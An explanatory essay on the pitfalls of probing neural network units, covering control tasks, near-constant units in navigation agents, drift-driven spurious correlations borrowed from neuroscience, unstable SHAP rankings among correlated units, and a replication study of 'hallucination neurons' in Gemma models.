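A probe can beat guessing because of the input and the architecture alone, an explanation that an untrained baseline rules out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore focuses on how much the trained model outperforms randomised copies of itself. In one of its examples, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained language model beat its randomised copies only slightly in the early layers, but clearly by the final ones.

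Sometimes a probe scores almost no better on a trained network than on an untrained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to design molecules, using 32,054 molecules as inputs. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and the trained network's advantage was at most 0.036 for any property. Yet only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had changed something that these probes did not detect. Likewise, the trained PointNav agents may still use reachability, even though the probe's success is no evidence that they learned it.

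When a probe scores higher on a trained agent than on the baseline, training may also have improved the encoding of a feature that occurs together with the concept, rather than of the concept itself. PointNav provides a likely example. Dwivedi and colleagues could predict how far an agent was from its starting point by probing trained agents but not untrained ones, and only when the GPS reading was available. Two of the twenty units that ranked highest for this distance were also relevant to the distance to the target, and walking towards a target often means walking away from the start. A better record of the distance to the target could therefore raise the probe's score for the distance from the start, even if no unit tracks the distance from the start.

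### Control tasks

A flexible probe might also do well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. In their main example, the real task is to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activity. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. There is no linguistic regularity to find, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They then define

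$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A small neural network used as a probe was right 97.3% of the time on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 4.5. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real task, at 97.2%, but was right only 71.2% of the time on the control task, giving a selectivity of 26.0. The linear probe's success is better evidence about the language model because this probe is much less able to memorise arbitrary labels.

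Barez and colleagues recommend reporting such controls and take high selectivity as a sign that the activity encodes the property. But high selectivity doesn't rule out that the probe relies on a companion of the property. In the example of the 1,000 steps, the distance unit would help a probe predict visibility but not random labels, so selectivity would be high even though it would be wrong to call the unit a visibility unit. A control task can expose only one companion, the identity of the item to which the random labels are attached. Hewitt and Liang found that a language model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but clearly lower selectivity, perhaps because probes could identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

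*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike the real one, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was the least selective by the control-task measure but the most selective by another test. Its explanation is that the activity may contain the information needed to learn the control task's labels even though they are random.

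The idea does not transfer directly to iSEE, because navigation has no obvious counterpart to a word. Assigning a random label to each spot on the floor would not work, because the validation episodes take place in different rooms. No spot from the training data recurs, so even a probe that had memorised every label would do no better than chance. Random labels for each target category would carry over to new rooms. A probe that learned them easily could recognise the target category, and could then exploit the fact that a refrigerator is in view more often than a bowl.

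### Removing a sensor, and changing the scene

Removing a sensor, as Dwivedi and colleagues did, shows whether the remaining inputs are enough to make a concept decodable. It can separate features that occur together only if they come from different sensors. The bowl's presence and its size in the image both come from the camera, so blanking the camera removes both. The altered input is also unlike anything the agent received in training. If random noise replaces the GPS reading, the noise spreads through the agent's memory, where it can obscure information from the image.

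A more precise approach is to change the concept while keeping the features that usually occur with it fixed. Researchers already build scenes this way to study the behaviour of robots and driving systems. CausalWorld, a simulator described in *WhatIf* (2026), lets users change an object's mass, size or colour separately. *WhatIf* itself copies a simulation partway through, keeping the same state and random seed, and tries different actions in each copy. *ReGen* (2025) generates driving scenes that differ only in the brake lights, to test whether a model judges another car's speed from its motion or uses the lights as a shortcut. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) changes a pedestrian, which should affect a driving plan, separately from the lighting, which should not. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) uses paired scenes to find irrelevant visual changes that alter a robot's actions. These tests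 compare behaviour or answers, but the same pairs of scenes would work equally well for comparing hidden units.

Klein's experiments with text suggest two refinements. One is to include placebo changes that should affect neither the concept nor the companion, since any edit may disturb the activity a little. The other is to choose among equally accurate probes by testing them on cases where the concept and the companion disagree. This takes less work because it needs labels but no new scenes. On restaurant reviews, biographies and first-person wording, it reduced sensitivity to the companion, with an average drop in ROC AUC of at most 0.012. However, it requires naming the companion in advance, and Klein says that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient.

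iSEE's forced paths make a paired test of unit 10 fairly simple. Researchers could replay the same human path in two versions of a room, one with the bowl and one with a different object of the same size in its place. At every step, the agent's position, the obstacles and the time since the start would be the same in both versions. If unit 10 also behaved identically in both, it would be responding to one of those features and not to the target.

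A third version could contain a bowl twice the normal size, which fills about as much of the image from 2 metres as a normal one does from 1 metre. If unit 10 then turned positive at about 2 metres, it would be tracking the bowl's size in the image rather than "target visibility" as AI2-THOR defines it.

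## Units that change slowly or hardly at all

Dwivedi and colleagues ranked the hidden units of the PointNav agent that has the smaller convolutional encoder, and unit 311 came first for distance from the starting point. A unit that encodes this distance should change as the agent walks away, but unit 311 barely changed. Its variance over the validation episodes was 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, or a standard deviation of about 0.00007, while a GRU unit can take values between −1 and 1.

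The researchers had expected the unit to follow the agent's progress. They suggest that the unit works with unit 406, whose value rises as the agent approaches the target. Unit 406 ranked first for the distance to the target and 11th for the distance from the start, so perhaps the probe combines a constant unit with a target-distance unit. They say iSEE, in its current form, cannot explain how several units jointly predict a concept.

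### How a tree can use an almost constant unit

A comparison in a decision tree depends only on whether a value is above or below a threshold. Suppose unit 311 is −0.70000 in half the samples and −0.70014 in the other half, which gives the reported standard deviation. A threshold of −0.70007 separates the two groups as cleanly as a threshold of 0 separates −1 from 1. Multiplying all the unit's values by 10,000 would change the threshold but not the predictions. XGBoost often sorts values into bins before choosing thresholds, but it spaces the bins by the number of samples, so a narrow range can get as many bins as a wide one.

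Rounding in computer arithmetic does not hide unit 311's variation either. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart between 0.5 and 1 and between −1 and −0.5. One standard deviation of the unit therefore covers more than 1,000 distinct values, and even more if the unit's level is closer to zero.

A linear probe would need a weight of about 7,000 to turn a difference of 0.00014 into a difference of 1 metre. A penalty on large weights, like the one Wijmans and colleagues used on their blind agents, would normally prevent such a large weight. But many researchers first rescale every unit to a standard deviation of 1, and then a linear probe can use unit 311 as easily as a tree can.

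If a unit is exactly constant in the training data, no threshold on it separates any samples, so a comparison on that unit never reduces the error and training never selects it. Since the unit appears in none of the trees, revealing its value never changes the expected prediction, and its SHAP value is zero in every sample under both ways of computing SHAP values. A constant unit also adds no information to unit 406 or any other unit. Unit 311 must therefore have varied in the training data, and the probe must have used that variation.

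### What unit 311 could be tracking

Dwivedi and colleagues do not determine what the variation consists of. The three explanations below are conjectures rather than their findings, but the recorded activity in AllenAI's repository should be enough to test them.

Unit 311 could be a faint clock. A drift of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per step would add up to 0.00024 over 480 steps, enough to produce the reported variance, and each step would still be several times the smallest difference a 32-bit number can represent. Elapsed time helps predict the distance from the start because the agent begins at distance zero and cannot get far in ten steps. It helps much less once a person has steered the agent around the room for a while. However, the distance from the start was predictable only with the GPS reading, which is some evidence against a clock. A clock that ran independently of the GPS should have remained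 somewhat useful to the probe without that reading.

Another possibility is that unit 311 has a level that stays fixed within an episode but differs between episodes. It might, for instance, reflect how far away the target was at the start, which the agent can obtain from its first GPS reading. Take two equally common kinds of episode, with the target initially 6 metres or 3 metres away, and suppose that the agent walks straight towards it. The distance from the start is then the initial distance to the target minus the current one. If unit 311 indicates the initial distance and unit 406 the current one, a probe that uses both can be exactly right:

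| Initial distance to target | Current distance to target | Distance from start | Credit to unit 311 | Credit to unit 406 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 m | 5 m | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 m | 2 m | 4 m | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 m | 1 m | 2 m | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 m | 2 m | 1 m | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The credits are SHAP values relative to the average distance from the start, which is 3 metres. Unit 311 never changes during an episode, yet it ranks above unit 406. This would explain the suggestion that the two units work together, if "constant" means constant within an episode.

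On the recorded paths, the person explored the room instead of walking straight to the target, so the subtraction would not be exact. The agent's starting distance from the target still limits how far it can be from its starting point. With the target 2 metres away, an agent that started 6 metres from it must be between 4 and 8 metres from its starting point, and one that started 3 metres from it must be between 1 and 5. A level that reflected the size of the room could help in a similar way, since an agent can get further from its start in a large room. Dwivedi and colleagues give a single variance for all the validation episodes and do not specify whether they pooled the steps or averaged the variances of separate episodes. If they averaged the variances, the level could differ between episodes by much more than 0.00007.

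The ranking could also result from a shift between the training rooms and the validation rooms. For example, unit 311 might lie above some threshold in half the training samples, where the average distance from the start is 4 metres, and below it in the other half, where the average is 2 metres. If it lies above the threshold at every step in the validation rooms, its SHAP value is +1 for every validation sample, relative to the training average of 3 metres. Its average absolute SHAP value of 1 then ranks it ahead of a unit that correctly moves the prediction up or down by 0.8, even though unit 311 doesn't distinguish between any of the validation samples. The effect would disappear if the SHAP calculation used validation samples as its background, because the average prediction would then already include the shift.

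The first step is to plot unit 311 on a magnified scale, separately for the training and validation episodes. Two permutations of its values on the validation data, without refitting the probe, would then distinguish the explanations. One shuffles the values across steps within each episode. The other swaps the unit's complete recordings between episodes, keeping the order of the steps.

| What unit 311 reflects | Error after shuffling within episodes | Error after exchanging whole recordings |
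|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | rises | hardly changes |
| A level related to the initial target distance or the room | does not change | rises |
| A shift between training and validation rooms | does not change | does not change |

Permutation shows whether the fitted probe relies on unit 311. Refitting the probe without that unit would show whether it can be replaced, because the trees can then use other units. If the validation score stayed the same, unit 311 would have added nothing that the other 511 units lacked. Rounding all 512 units to three decimals before refitting would remove most of the variation in every near-constant unit while leaving unit 406 practically intact. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the most relevant units for this distance as nearly constant, so this would be a quick check on the whole top of the ranking.

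The unit's fixed level might also have no relation to the target or the room and just differ from one episode to the next. A flexible probe could still use it to recognise the 59 training episodes and learn that the agent was, on average, further from its start in some than in others. In the validation episodes, the unit would still change the predictions, and so receive SHAP credit, without making them more accurate. Neuroscientists have had much the same problem with real neurons.

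### Random-walk neurons

An action value is the reward that an animal expects from an action, such as choosing the left of two options. Many studies have reported neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, whose firing follows the value of one action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the standard method of finding such neurons. The method fits each neuron's spike counts to the two action values and classifies the neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two relationships is statistically significant. They simulated an animal that learned by trial and error which of two actions was more likely to be rewarded. Each session had four blocks with different reward probabilities and lasted 174 trials on average.

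They then simulated 20,000 neurons unrelated to the task. Each neuron's firing rate followed a random walk, changing by a small random amount from one trial to the next. The standard method labelled 42% of them as action-value neurons, where just under 10% would be expected by chance. It also labelled 42% of the simulated neurons that really did follow an action value.

Real recordings gave similar results. When the researchers matched the simulated action values with neurons from unrelated experiments, the method classed 36% of cells from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of cells from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as "action-value neurons". Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared the activity of about 40,000 neurons from 58 mice with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. Some 70% correlated significantly with the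 price, but only 4.9% did with a series of random numbers. Filtering the slow trends out of the price removed most of the spurious correlations.

Ordinary significance tests fail here because they count every trial as independent evidence. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives a simple example. In one task, the side where a stimulus is more likely to appear switches about every 100 trials. The electrode loses contact with a neuron after the first 100 trials, which happened to be a "left" block. The neuron then appears to fire much more in left blocks. Hundreds of trials seem to support this, but the only evidence is that one loss of contact coincided with one block change.

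A longer recording does not solve the problem. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks and found just as many false action-value neurons. For random walks, the share of false detections should even increase, because a weaker correlation is enough to pass the test as the number of trials grows, while the accidental correlations between two random walks do not shrink to match.

### Fifty-nine episodes or 28,000 samples

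An agent's hidden units are at least as prone to slow change as neurons are, because neighbouring steps share most of their view and their memory. For two unrelated series whose memory of the past fades steadily, a standard approximation gives the number of independent samples that $n$ steps are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1 - r_u r_c}{1 + r_u r_c}$$

Here $r_u$ is the correlation between neighbouring values of the unit, and $r_c$ is the same for the concept. If both are 0.99, the 28,000 training samples in iSEE are equivalent to about 280 independent ones. If the unit and the concept are both constant within each episode, as room size is, the samples are equivalent to at most 59 independent ones, one per episode.

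With 28,000 independent samples, a correlation above about 0.012 would be significant at the usual 5% level, but with 59 samples it would have to exceed about 0.26. Around 26 of 512 unrelated units would exceed 0.26 by chance, and the strongest would typically reach about 0.4 if the units were independent of one another. Someone who searched all 512 units for the best match to an episode-level concept would probably find one that looked convincing.

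Dwivedi and colleagues validated their probes on different episodes in different rooms, which was an important precaution. The usual practice of holding out time points from the same recording would not have been enough. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, demonstrated this with simulated neurons that drifted slowly and had no relation to behaviour. When the test trials were chosen at random from the same session, the neurons appeared to predict a drifting behavioural variable in all 1,000 simulations. This still happened in 92% of simulations when the test set was made up of blocks of consecutive trials, and in 61% when the probe was trained only on earlier trials and tested on later ones. Slow drift makes the held-out trials resemble the training trials, so a chance pattern in the training trials carries over to them.

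Testing a probe on entirely new episodes removes that kind of accident from its score, although with 42 validation episodes the score is still quite uncertain for a concept that changes slowly. New episodes help less with the ranking of units, because SHAP also counts a unit as important when it moves the probe towards wrong predictions. They do not help with a trend that every episode shares.

At the start of an episode, for example, the agent has no visit history, and towards the end it has visited much of the room. A unit that tracked only elapsed time would therefore predict visit history in new rooms too, so a good validation score does not show that a unit encodes visit history rather than elapsed time.

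### Swapping whole episodes

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose comparing how well each neuron's activity fits the action values from its own session and from all the other sessions. If a neuron follows an action value, its activity should fit the values from its own session better, so they count it as following one only if that fit stands out. The activity and the values keep their slow drifts when they are paired across sessions, so accidental correlations are as common in the mismatched pairs as they would be in the correct one.

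Among the random-walk neurons, the share labelled as action-value neurons fell to about the 10% expected by chance. The test also missed more of the genuine action-value neurons, detecting 29% of them instead of 42%. The researchers then applied it to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The standard analysis had labelled 32% of those neurons as action-value neurons at a stricter significance level, and swapping sessions reduced this to 3.6%. In Meijer's study, the share of neurons that appeared to track cryptocurrency prices fell from about 70% to 5.6%.

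Swapping whole sessions matters because shuffling individual time points destroys the slow drift, so the real series is compared with series that are much less likely to correlate with anything. Meijer also tried shuffling the time points of the price, which is a more common check, and 41.5% of the neurons remained significant.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, defended the existence of action-value neurons using recordings from 27 rats. After session swapping, the share of such neurons was lower but still significantly above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. They argue that swapping was too strict for their experiment because all sessions had the same block structure. The better side changed at each new block, and the blocks were of similar length, so the action values in one session often resembled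 those in another, or their mirror image. This similarity made genuine action-value neurons harder to detect by comparison with other sessions.

That argument is sound, and it makes the neurons that did pass more convincing. Shin and colleagues also used a method that scrambles the timing of a neuron's slow and fast fluctuations while preserving their strength. Harris found that methods of this kind produce many false positives, but Shin and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 5%, as there should be. The difference probably arises because their simulated neurons had a memory that faded within about ten trials, while the blocks lasted about 40, so the simulation contained little of the slow drift that causes false positives. Their session-swapping results are better evidence for their findings.

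When researchers study an agent, episodes can take the place of sessions. To test a unit for visit history, they would compare how well its activity in one episode predicts the labels from that episode with how well it predicts the labels from the other 41 validation episodes. A unit that acts as a clock would do about equally well in both cases. Harris points out that if each session of an animal experiment records different neurons, the test can only establish that the population as a whole is related to behaviour. Unit 311 is the same unit in every episode, so researchers can test it on its own, and they can run as many episodes as they like.

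The problem that Shin and colleagues describe also applies here. If the agent starts every episode at a distance of zero and moves gradually outwards, the distances will be similar across episodes, and the test may miss a unit that tracks distance. Differences between rooms cause the opposite error. A unit that reflects the size of the room fits its own episode better than others, so it passes the test without tracking the agent's distance from its start. Exchanging recordings only between episodes in the same room would largely prevent this second error.

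Swapping also does not show which of several related quantities a unit tracks. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that tracked only the probability of choosing an action, in a model that never computed action values. The standard method still labelled 38% of them as action-value neurons. The choice probability is related to both action values, but in noisy data often only one of the two relationships reaches significance, and the method treats the other as absent. Lists of top-ranked units can lead to the same mistake. A top-ten list would include unit 406 for the distance to the target but omit it for the distance from the start, where it ranks 11th.

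### Pseudosessions and shifts in time

A stronger control is possible if the experimenter randomizes when the concept is present. In what Harris calls the pseudosession method, a computer generates many alternative schedules using the same random rule that produced the real one. The researchers then compare how well the recorded activity fits the real schedule with how well it fits each alternative. If the activity is unrelated to the schedule, the real schedule is just another draw from the rule, so it is no more likely than any alternative to fit best, however slowly the activity drifts. The method works with any measure of fit, since a poor measure can hide real effects but can't create false ones.

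A simulator could make a bowl appear and disappear at random times along one of iSEE's forced paths while the camera moves exactly as before. If unit 10 fitted the real schedule better than it fitted 95% of a thousand alternative schedules, slow drift would no longer be a plausible explanation. Neither would the agent's distance from the bowl's location, because that distance does not depend on the schedule. The unit might still respond to any object that suddenly appears, so a second object should appear and disappear on its own schedule.

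Forced paths are important for this design because an agent that steers itself may turn towards the bowl when it appears. The later images then depend on the schedule, and an alternative schedule would no longer match the path the agent took. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, deal with the same difficulty in animals whose behaviour affects what they are shown next. They draw only alternatives consistent with everything the animal did and received, before and after the moment in question.

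In one simulated task, a stimulus appears once the subject has refrained from pressing a button for a random interval, and the next press brings a reward. To test whether the subject can see the stimulus or only notices the rewards, the researchers redraw the interval for every trial from the range that would have led to the same press being rewarded. The test gave a false alarm in 48 of 1,000 simulations with a subject that pressed at random, and it detected a subject that could see the stimulus in 997 of 1,000. But some experiments leave nothing to redraw. For example, if an agent always walks to its target and stops there, its path is consistent with only one target. Researchers can avoid this problem by forcing the path or by replaying it with another goal as the input.

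In existing recordings, many concepts, such as whether the way ahead is blocked, were not under random control. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) describes a test for these concepts that needs only one recording. The test measures how well the middle part of one series fits the simultaneous part of the other, then repeats the measurement with the other series shifted by 1 to $N$ steps in each direction. If the two series are connected from moment to moment, they should fit best without a shift.

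With $N = 19$, the unshifted fit has to be better than all 38 shifted ones. If the two series are unrelated and the statistical behaviour of the shifted one does not change over time, this happens at most 5% of the time. A position is a local best if its fit is better than that of every other position within 19 steps. Two local bests cannot lie within 19 steps of each other, because each would need a better fit than the other, so any 20 consecutive positions contain at most one. Under these assumptions, every position is equally likely to be a local best, so that chance is at most 1 in 20. In Meijer's data, the shift test reduced the share of cryptocurrency neurons to 4.2%.

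The condition about time seriously restricts the test's use on agents. In every episode, the distance from the start begins at zero, visit history begins blank, and the agent's memory normally begins in the same state. The test therefore suits a concept like front reachability, which has no obvious trend, better than distance from the start. It can't assess a unit whose level is fixed within an episode, because shifting a constant changes nothing. If unit 311 is such a unit, the appropriate test is exchanging recordings between episodes.

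In Harris's simulations, shifting a recording in a circle instead produced many more false positives. This method moves the end of the recording to the beginning so as not to lose any data, but the join creates a sudden jump that the real recording does not have. The jump makes the shifted versions fit worse, so the real one looks special. Subtracting a trend beforehand was not reliable either, since some slow change usually remained.

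### Almost constant, dormant and idle

A unit that hardly varies may look like one the agent has stopped using. Research on deep reinforcement learning has a related concept, the dormant neuron, which Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define a score for each unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units:

$$s_i = \frac{\text{average of } |h_i|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \text{average of } |h_k|}$$

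The averages run over a set of inputs, and $h_i$ is the unit's activity. A score of 1 means the unit is as active as the average unit in its layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold, such as 0.025 or 0.1.

The number of dormant units grew steadily while agents learned to play Atari games. The main cause appears to be that an agent's training targets keep changing as it learns. In image recognition, the number fell during training with fixed labels and rose when the researchers kept reshuffling the labels. When they removed dormant units from agents during training, the agents performed as well as before. This test counted only units with a score of exactly zero as dormant, so removing one could not affect the agent's output at the time. The unchanged performance therefore suggests that these units would not have become useful again later.

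Dormancy depends on the size of a unit's activity, not how much it varies. Suppose the average activity in a layer is 0.5. A unit that always stays very close to −0.7 has a score of 1.4, which is far from dormant, although it carries almost no information. A unit that is +0.01 when the target is visible and −0.01 when it is not has a score of 0.02. It counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.025, even though it detects the target perfectly. Dwivedi and colleagues show unit 311 with a negative response but don't report its average level, so it may or may not be dormant.

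The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes dormant units from saturated ones, whose output hardly changes even when their input does. Its example is a unit that applies the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A GRU uses the same function for its candidate values. If the input to tanh changes from −5 to −4.5, the output changes from about −0.99991 to −0.99975, a difference of 0.00016. Saturation could therefore explain how an ordinary signal became the tiny variation in unit 311, which a tree probe can still read.

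Low activity is also a poor sign of an idle unit in newer networks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*. Where a network adds up the outputs of several branches, the summed activity does not show what each branch contributed. Where the activation function allows negative outputs, a unit with a value near zero may still be active. Normalisation layers rescale the activity of a whole layer, so a unit's value depends partly on the other units. In a task where a simulated dog had to learn to walk, resetting units with low activity missed many that had stopped learning and erased others that were still learning well.

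One proposal is to replace activity in the score with the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the training error responds to a small change in the unit. The two scores worked about equally well for choosing which units to reset in simple networks, and the gradient worked better in newer ones. The gradient score is a better indicator of whether a unit can still learn, but it does not show what the unit encodes, because a nearly constant unit may have a large gradient and a unit that tracks the target perfectly may have a small one.

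A rough calculation is more informative about unit 311 than either score. If the unit has a weight of 2 in the agent's final layer, a change of 0.00014 in the unit changes an action's score by 0.00028, and the probability of that action by less than 0.01 percentage points. The unit also influences other units at later steps through weights, so that effect should be similarly small unless some of those weights are enormous. The tree probe isn't limited in this way and can turn the same 0.00014 into a difference of several metres in its prediction. The unit's variation is therefore far more useful to the probe than it can be to the agent.

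A near-constant unit with a level of −0.7 and a weight of 2 lowers the action's score by 1.4 at every step, so it can appear important in an ablation test that sets it to zero. Replacing it with its average would leave the agent's behaviour practically unchanged. Dwivedi and colleagues removed the top distance-from-start units by replacing them with their averages, so the sharp loss of performance that followed must have come from units in the group other than the near-constant one.

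## Several units carrying the same information

In one of the PointNav agents, unit 406 ranks first for the distance to the target, but other units may encode that distance too. A second unit could have nearly the same activity at every step and still rank low, because adding it would barely improve a probe that already uses unit 406. Such pairs are likely in a GRU, because many of its units are correlated.

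### Two identical units

Suppose hidden units A and B are both +1 when the target is visible and −1 when it is not, and the target is visible in half the recorded steps. Three common kinds of probe can all predict visibility perfectly from these units, but they give different results for which unit matters.

A decision tree needs only one comparison, such as whether A is above 0. Comparing B would work equally well, so the choice may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the units are stored. No error remains after that comparison, so the tree never uses the other unit. If the tree picked A, then B has a SHAP value of zero at every step, which is correct for the tree because its predictions do not depend on B.

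XGBoost's documentation describes the same case. When two features, A and B, are perfectly correlated, boosting puts all the importance on one of them, and the user has to look for other features that correlate with it. A random forest fits its trees independently, so about half of them use A and half use B. Each unit then gets half the importance. With ten copies, each would get a tenth and might be overlooked.

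A linear probe predicts $aA + bB$ and should output +1 or −1. Since A and B are identical, only the sum of the weights affects the prediction. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, and the form of the penalty determines how the two units share the credit. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights (an L2 penalty), so it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$$

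The minimum is at $a = b = 1/(2+\lambda)$, or about 0.48 each if $\lambda = 0.1$. The lasso penalises the absolute sizes of the weights (an L1 penalty) and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2 + \lambda(|a|+|b|)$$

Now any two non-negative weights that add up to $1-\lambda$ are equally good. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights could be 0.9 and 0, or 0 and 0.9, or 0.3 and 0.6. Breheny works through an equivalent example in the lecture notes *Stability and the elastic net* and points out that one common fitting algorithm gives different weights depending on the order of the features. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) proved the general result that, when two features are identical, a strictly convex penalty such as ridge gives them equal weights, whereas the lasso has no unique solution. Their elastic net adds the ridge and lasso penalties, so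 it can drop useless features but keep correlated ones together.

All of this concerns the probe. The agent may read A, B or both. Suppose it stops when a score exceeds 0.5, and the score is 2A in one agent, 2B in another and A + B in a third. The three agents behave identically as long as nobody intervenes. Mean ablation, which here means setting a unit to 0, tells them apart. These are the scores when the target is visible:

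| Agent's score | No ablation | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher whose tree happened to use A would ablate A. The second agent would still stop at the target because it reads only B, and the third would still stop because a score of 1 is still above 0.5. Both agents use target visibility, but the researcher could easily conclude from these results that neither does. Ablating A and B together would reveal the mistake.

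### Correlated units and refitted probes

Real units are rarely identical, but strong correlation is enough to make a ranking arbitrary. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies boosted trees with SHAP values, the combination that iSEE uses. If the first tree uses unit A, it removes part of the signal that A shares with unit B, and the error left for later trees slightly favours A. This small advantage accumulates over many trees.

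The study measured how well the rankings from repeated runs agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9 between related features, an ordinary tuned model scored 0.958. A single model with about 15,000 trees scored lower, at 0.938, so a bigger probe does not necessarily give a more stable ranking. Averaging the SHAP values of independently trained models gave about 0.977. Averaging helped far more on a breast cancer dataset, raising the score from 0.376 to 0.925.

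Tree depth also matters. In tests for *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), trees of depth 10, the depth used in iSEE, made 2.2 to 2.6 times as many comparisons on the leading feature of a correlated group as on the others. At depth 3 the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.3. The simplest version of the paper's theory predicts a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ for a correlation of $\rho$. At a correlation of 0.95 this is about 10, which greatly overestimates the effect for deep trees. At a correlation of 0.3 it is about 1.1, but the measured ratio at depth 10 was already 2.2.

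Their main theorem, which does not depend on that formula, is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when one of two equally good fits of a probe gives A more credit than B and the other does the opposite. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one fit and B first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both fits, and a complete ranking has to put either A or B first. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings whose order changed in this way when the researchers retrained the model.

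Giving up completeness is the most sensible choice for naming units. Caraker and colleagues average the credit over at least 25 refits, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Where two features are interchangeable, they report a tie, which is less striking than naming one feature but is what the data supports.

For iSEE, refitting with a new random seed would probably not be enough, because XGBoost by default uses every sample and feature for each tree, so the trees would come out the same. Resampling whole training episodes would vary the fits. If unit 10 then came first for target visibility in nearly every refit, its rank would not be an accident of one fit. But it would still be unclear whether the agent uses unit 10 or a similar unit.

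### "Hallucination neurons" in language models

Language models provide a more thoroughly tested case. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons (hidden units in its feed-forward layers) are enough to predict hallucinations reliably. They also found that intervening on these neurons affects how readily the model complies with what users ask or suggest.

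*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim using two related models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version MedGemma 4B, and three sets of questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly all ten times or not at all. They fitted an L1 probe to 348,160 neurons and selected those with nonzero weights. This left between two and nine neurons for each combination of model and dataset.

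The detection result replicated. For Gemma, the probe's ROC AUC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. The researchers proposed five diagnostics to test whether only the selected neurons would work. In the table, overlap is the number of neurons two selections share, divided by the number of distinct neurons across both.

| Diagnostic | Cause for concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
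| Correlation of each selected neuron with unselected ones | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative | 19 of 22 neurons |
| Average overlap between selections from resampled training data | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Share of L1 choices that are also among the top neurons of an L2 probe | Below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| Effect of suppressing the neurons, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No effect beyond that of random neurons | Small but significant effects |
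| Overlap between selections from different datasets or models | At or near zero | 0 to 0.29 |

The first three results are for Gemma. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb, and the one for resampling is strict when a selection is small. If two selections of four neurons differ in one neuron, they share three of five distinct neurons, an overlap of only 0.6. On BioASQ, an overlap of 0.69 between selections of about eight means that only one or two neurons changed, which is fairly stable. The disagreement between L1 and L2 is harder to dismiss. We would expect it if a selected neuron had many near-copies, because L1 can put all the weight on one of them while L2 spreads it so thinly that none ranks high.

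There is also more direct evidence that different neurons carry the same information. The selections from NQ-Open and BioASQ had no neuron in common, yet the probe trained on NQ-Open reached a ROC AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in Gemma's selections from TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's selection from BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating it alone, but no neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's selections.

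Suppressing nine neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and suppressing seven in MedGemma lowered its accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops from the unmodified model were statistically significant. Suppressing random neurons instead gave accuracies of 48.2% on TriviaQA and 50.4% on BioASQ, so on TriviaQA only about 1 of the 2.4 percentage points seems specific to the selected neurons. The drops are also a little odd, since suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations might be expected to raise accuracy.

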